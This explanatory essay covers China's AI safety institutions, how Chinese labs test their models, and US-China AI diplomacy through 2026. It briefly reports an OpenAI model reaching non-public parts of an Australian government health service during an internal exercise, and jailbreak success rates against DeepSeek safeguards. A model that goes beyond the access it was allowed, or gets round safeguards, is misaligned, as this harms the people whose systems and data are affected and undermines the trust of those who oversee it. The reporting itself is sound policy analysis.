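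The resentment in ChinaTalk's round-up was therefore probably not typical of how Chinese media treat Western writing on AI safety. The comparison is imperfect, because editors can remove mentions of China from an essay on AI risk much more easily than from an interview about export controls. Readers' views are also hard to infer from a neutral summary.

### CnAISDA, a safety institute without a laboratory

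CnAISDA also made its debut in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's equivalent of the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, lists the founders:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
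- three state-backed labs: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently been competing to become China's AI safety institute. With a network, the government did not have to choose among them.

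Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. In its founding document, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. That is more explicit than anything in the companies' pledge. But the researchers could find no dedicated staff or budget at CnAISDA, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees, and unlike CnAISDA, it tests advanced models itself.

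Some of its members do run tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. They used testing software from the British institute. Triolo, in his part of the 2026 conference report, calls the laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator. However, he found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release or that its results affect regulatory approval. It also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

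An anonymous essayist wrote in ChinaTalk in spring 2025 that CnAISDA was mostly a "talk shop" so far, but saw signs that its ideas were reaching the leadership. In April, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and had called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The essayist thought this language resembled the CnAISDA document and inferred that the leadership was listening to Yao and Xue Lan. That may be right, as Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. But Chinese officials use the same terms for floods and epidemics, so Xi's speechwriters could have chosen them without CnAISDA's influence.

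### Do "safety" and anquan now mean the same thing?

Singer saw the December 2024 pledge as part of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed in mid-2025, citing mainly the CAC's chatbot standard, to which ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had contributed. He concluded that when the signatories promised to test for anquan, they probably meant it in the Party's sense, which puts political control first.

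He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's suggested some programmes, alongside government-sponsored ones. The answers show that political control extends to English. They don't show whether these companies also test whether their models help with biological weapons, since a company can censor its chatbot and still run such tests.

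Colville has the better case on the pledge. The text names no catastrophic threat, and AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, the think tank that announced the pledge, has drawn a similar contrast between foreign tests, which tend to emphasise frontier risks, and Chinese tests, which focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Singer and colleagues are more persuasive about the research institutes. Yao's warnings and the Shanghai tests concern the same dangers that worry Western researchers, regardless of what the CAC means by anquan.

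Reports from 2026 point to the same division. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin heard that labs generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, while Triolo was impressed by how far the safety community had developed. Both may be right, since Graylin was describing mainly companies and regulators, and Triolo mainly institutes. In his speech there, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought this could indicate worry about unpredictable systems, but suggested that the Party's idea of human control may be broader and include preserving human judgement.

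In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, Matt Sheehan offered an explanation for the labs' lack of interest. He said their testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the American level because they already had so many government requirements to meet and did not add voluntary tests. American labs had faced few requirements and put more effort into voluntary testing. If he is right, the content rules that Colville criticises have also crowded out the tests that Singer hoped to see.

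Sheehan also suggested, in what he called a "half-baked" theory, that Chinese experts doubt the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, disagreed. He argued that the Party plans obsessively for catastrophe and that its lack of concern came from assumptions about what AI can do. Convincing test results could change Chinese minds if Gewirtz is right, but they would matter less under Sheehan's theory.

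### What later tests found

In early 2025, Amodei said DeepSeek had "no blocks whatsoever". That was no longer true by 2026, when *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had built-in safeguards. But attackers with little skill got past them in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every area tested, including biological threats. These results suggest that the problem persisted, though they cannot confirm Amodei's original claim because they involve a newer model.

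Researchers also break the safeguards of DeepSeek's American rivals, so that figure alone does not show that DeepSeek is worse. CAISI compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 directly with American reference models and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions. But such comparisons depend on which American models are chosen. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 podcast episode, describes Chinese safeguards as weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic but closer to those of other American companies.

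Chinese test results are harder to use. In July 2025 CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, and the other two fell outside those classes. These were apparently coding models, so the grades have little bearing on biological weapons. CAICT also anonymises most of the test results it reports, which spares the companies embarrassment but prevents users from avoiding the riskiest models.

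Concordia AI monitors frontier models. In May 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By October, it had also reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Some Chinese labs had begun to pay attention to dangers that the CAC's content tests do not cover.

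## Bletchley, Geneva and the prospects for US–China cooperation

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, the Oxford doctoral student Sihao Huang argued that China wanted other governments to regard it as a responsible AI power, and that it also wanted to protect its access to the technology and its control at home.

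### What China asked for in October 2023

Earlier Chinese papers had called for AI rules suited to each country's "national conditions". The initiative made national sovereignty a separate principle, under which China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. Huang compared this to the fear of losing control that Chinese policymakers had shown after ChatGPT came out.

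China also said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. The call for open-source AI fits this position, since a country that cannot afford to train a model can still download one. ChinaTalk's editor pointed out that the call was awkward because the CAC had recently blocked Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open models.

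The attacks on "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" were aimed at the United States and its export controls. China had already complained of "malicious obstruction" in a position paper of November 2022, and its ambassador had made a similar speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023. China wanted any new institutions to come out of the United Nations, where developing countries have far more say than in the G7, a group of rich democracies.

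The rest of the text is closer to what Western governments were proposing at the time: risk-based testing, systems that people can monitor and trace, joint work against misuse by terrorists, and AI that "always remains under human control". Huang noticed that the official English version used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety", and thought this might signal a turn towards practical policy. The evidence for this is thin, because the Chinese word anquan means both and the change may only reflect a translator's preference.

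Huang concluded that democracies could work with China on shared dangers, as they do on climate and nuclear weapons, without compromising on ethics. But one of his own examples suggests that China's signature on an unenforced text is a poor guide to what it will do. In 2021, China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that, by his account, would have banned its own practices.

### China at Bletchley

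China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. On 1 November he shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, as Henshall reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Raimondo's department ran the export controls that China had just denounced. Wu's speech followed the initiative closely. He repeated its claim to equal rights and its call for open source, and said China was willing to work with others on AI safety.

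China then signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of human control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. By signing, the Chinese government acknowledged frontier risks, which the Interim Measures do not mention.

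The declaration's signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies, cooperating "as appropriate" and allowing for national circumstances. They also agreed to meet again. The text does not limit what anyone may build, and it does not provide for inspections or penalties. China could sign it without changing any of its rules, and the allowance for national circumstances suited its insistence on sovereignty.

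Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day. Britain had reserved it for "like-minded" governments, did not list China among them and declined to explain why. China was also missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. However, the Chinese science ministry said on the Friday after the summit that Wu had attended Thursday's ministerial meeting, according to The Japan Times. Both accounts can be true if Wu attended and Britain preferred not to publicize it. His attendance matters less than the fact that China did not back that day's statement on testing new models before release.

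### Geneva, from both sides

Getting AI onto the two presidents' agenda had taken some persistence. Gewirtz, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea a "cold shoulder". It resented the export controls and did not want to discuss safety in the middle of a race. He thought it changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. Sullivan also raised the subject with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister.

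Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. This was a Track 1 (government-to-government) dialogue, unlike the Track 2 meetings of scholars and former officials. The two sides issued no joint statement, so the public record consists of their separate readouts.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
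| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should serve people, with the UN as the main channel for governing it |
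| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

The American readout omits China's objection to the chip controls, and the Chinese readout omits the American accusation that China had misused AI. Both complaints concerned the rivalry between the two countries, although the talks were supposed to be about risks they share.

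The Americans sent technology specialists to the meeting, while China put Yang, a diplomat for American affairs, in charge, which suggests that Beijing saw it largely as bilateral diplomacy. But Yang brought officials from the CAC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the state planning commission, so the agencies that write China's AI rules were at least represented.

The two governments held no second round of talks while Biden was in office. They did support each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, an American one in March 2024 on safe AI systems and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities.

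### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. This time the commitment appeared in both governments' readouts in much the same words.

The United States gave up nothing, because it had already made this promise with Britain and France in 2022. American officials had been publicly urging China and Russia to match it. The United States gained China's agreement at a time when Beijing was avoiding such subjects. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in September it had declined to endorse a blueprint for responsible military AI that about sixty countries supported.

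The promise covers only the decision to launch, though. It does not cover the software that detects an incoming missile, assesses whether the alarm is real or recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide may depend heavily on all three. A government could keep the promise fully and its leader could still start a war because of a faulty model's output. There is also no way to check compliance, and it is hard to imagine one that either military would accept.

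### The case for talking, and its limits

American and Chinese scientists were working together long before their governments met. In a 2023 episode with Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Hadrien Pouget, Schneider asked what this collaboration looked like and whether wider tensions would disrupt it. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers with American and Chinese co-authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and far exceeded the number for any other pair of countries. In 2021, however, it rose by only about 2 percent. Joint papers help researchers understand one another's methods, but most have nothing to do with safety, and the researchers cannot make commitments for governments or companies.

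The US government lost interest when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked AI safety, so the United States no longer wanted the dialogue it had spent years requesting. At the Paris summit that February, China signed the joint declaration and the United States refused.

By the time Gewirtz and Sheehan appeared on ChinaTalk in May 2026, on the eve of a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, the administration had changed its tone. Gewirtz attributed this to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed officials once the company began briefing them. He argued more generally that some people in each country had hoped to become so dominant that safety would stop mattering, but that more capable models from any country also give criminals and others more ways to do harm. This counts against relying on a lead alone,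 which was central to Amodei's plan.

Schneider also argued from China's self-interest. If Chinese labs are nine months behind, they will have their own Mythos in nine months. By then other countries may have fixed the flaws it can exploit, leaving China's water treatment plants among the easiest targets for ransomware. He expected Chinese authorities to start testing for more than anti-Party content when "things hit the fan".

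Sheehan had "very low expectations" that diplomacy would produce a grand bargain in which each country holds back on condition that the other does, or a hotline that either would pick up as soon as something went wrong. His impression, which he said was not based on inside information, was that the Americans were pushing the subject and the Chinese were not.

Sheehan wanted officials and specialists to talk about how to test models for dangerous abilities, though each country would still run its own tests. A dangerous Chinese model is a problem for everyone, so Americans have a selfish reason to help improve the weaker Chinese tests. But knowing how to test for a capability can also help a lab build it. For example, a good test of whether a model can break into a power station sets out the steps a successful attack requires, and engineers can train a model on those steps. People who work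 on evaluations disagree about how serious this problem is. After talking with them, Sheehan thought fairly high-level information could be shared safely.

There would be people to talk to on the Chinese side. A few months earlier, China had set up a working group on technical standards for AI anquan under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two bodies under the CAC had also given misuse and loss of control more prominence in the 2025 version of their roadmap for AI risks. When Sheehan asked people involved what this meant, they told him the subject was now on the agenda but they had not decided what they thought about it. An American hoping to influence Chinese testing would probably have a better chance at this stage than after the rules are written.

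Gewirtz doubted that the presidents themselves would go into nearly this much detail. He expected them to agree that AI matters and leave others to work out what to do.

### The dialogue returns in 2026

In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a "first" AI dialogue with the US, held during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that trade mechanism, since the two governments had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Including AI in trade talks helps because trade negotiators meet often and both presidents care about the results. The risk is that either side may treat AI safety as something to trade or withhold.

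Xi visited the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, he said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, continue the dialogue, and work together to prevent the abuse of AI. Trump agreed that they should keep talking because AI concerned the future of humanity.

The official texts followed within two days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise nearly match. In both, the two sides will discuss risks and benefits, meet again in November ("by November" in the American text)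 and open a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Beijing still held its 2023 position. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, replied that the UN should remain the main channel. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

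In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange on testing is close to what Sheehan had recommended. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list either subject, so the plan may be only an American one.

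Sheehan's forecast about a hotline now looks too pessimistic in one respect, since the governments agreed four months later to create something like one. But he doubted that anyone would use it promptly, and there is still no evidence about that. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

A case EconoTimes mentions shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about such an incident, since the model was American but the system was Australian and the known damage was small. A low threshold for notification will lead companies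 and officials to resist disclosing embarrassing failures to a rival, while a high one may mean a warning comes too late. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

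Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI anquan risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That could include weapons, but Xi was saying what the countries should do, in language China has used since 2023, and Xinhua does not present it as a new agreement. The 2024 nuclear promise was narrower but much better documented, because both governments put it in writing. The evidence for the broader promise is mainly one American official's statement in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the broader promise would work.

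Xi met Trump even though the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again three days earlier, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Export controls were one reason Beijing was unreceptive under Biden, but they evidently no longer prevent it from discussing AI. They may also give Washington less leverage than it assumes. Gewirtz said in May that Chinese regulators were stopping labs from buying Nvidia chips for fear of dependence, and Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China could still buy under licence.

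It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the AI exchange promised for November. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
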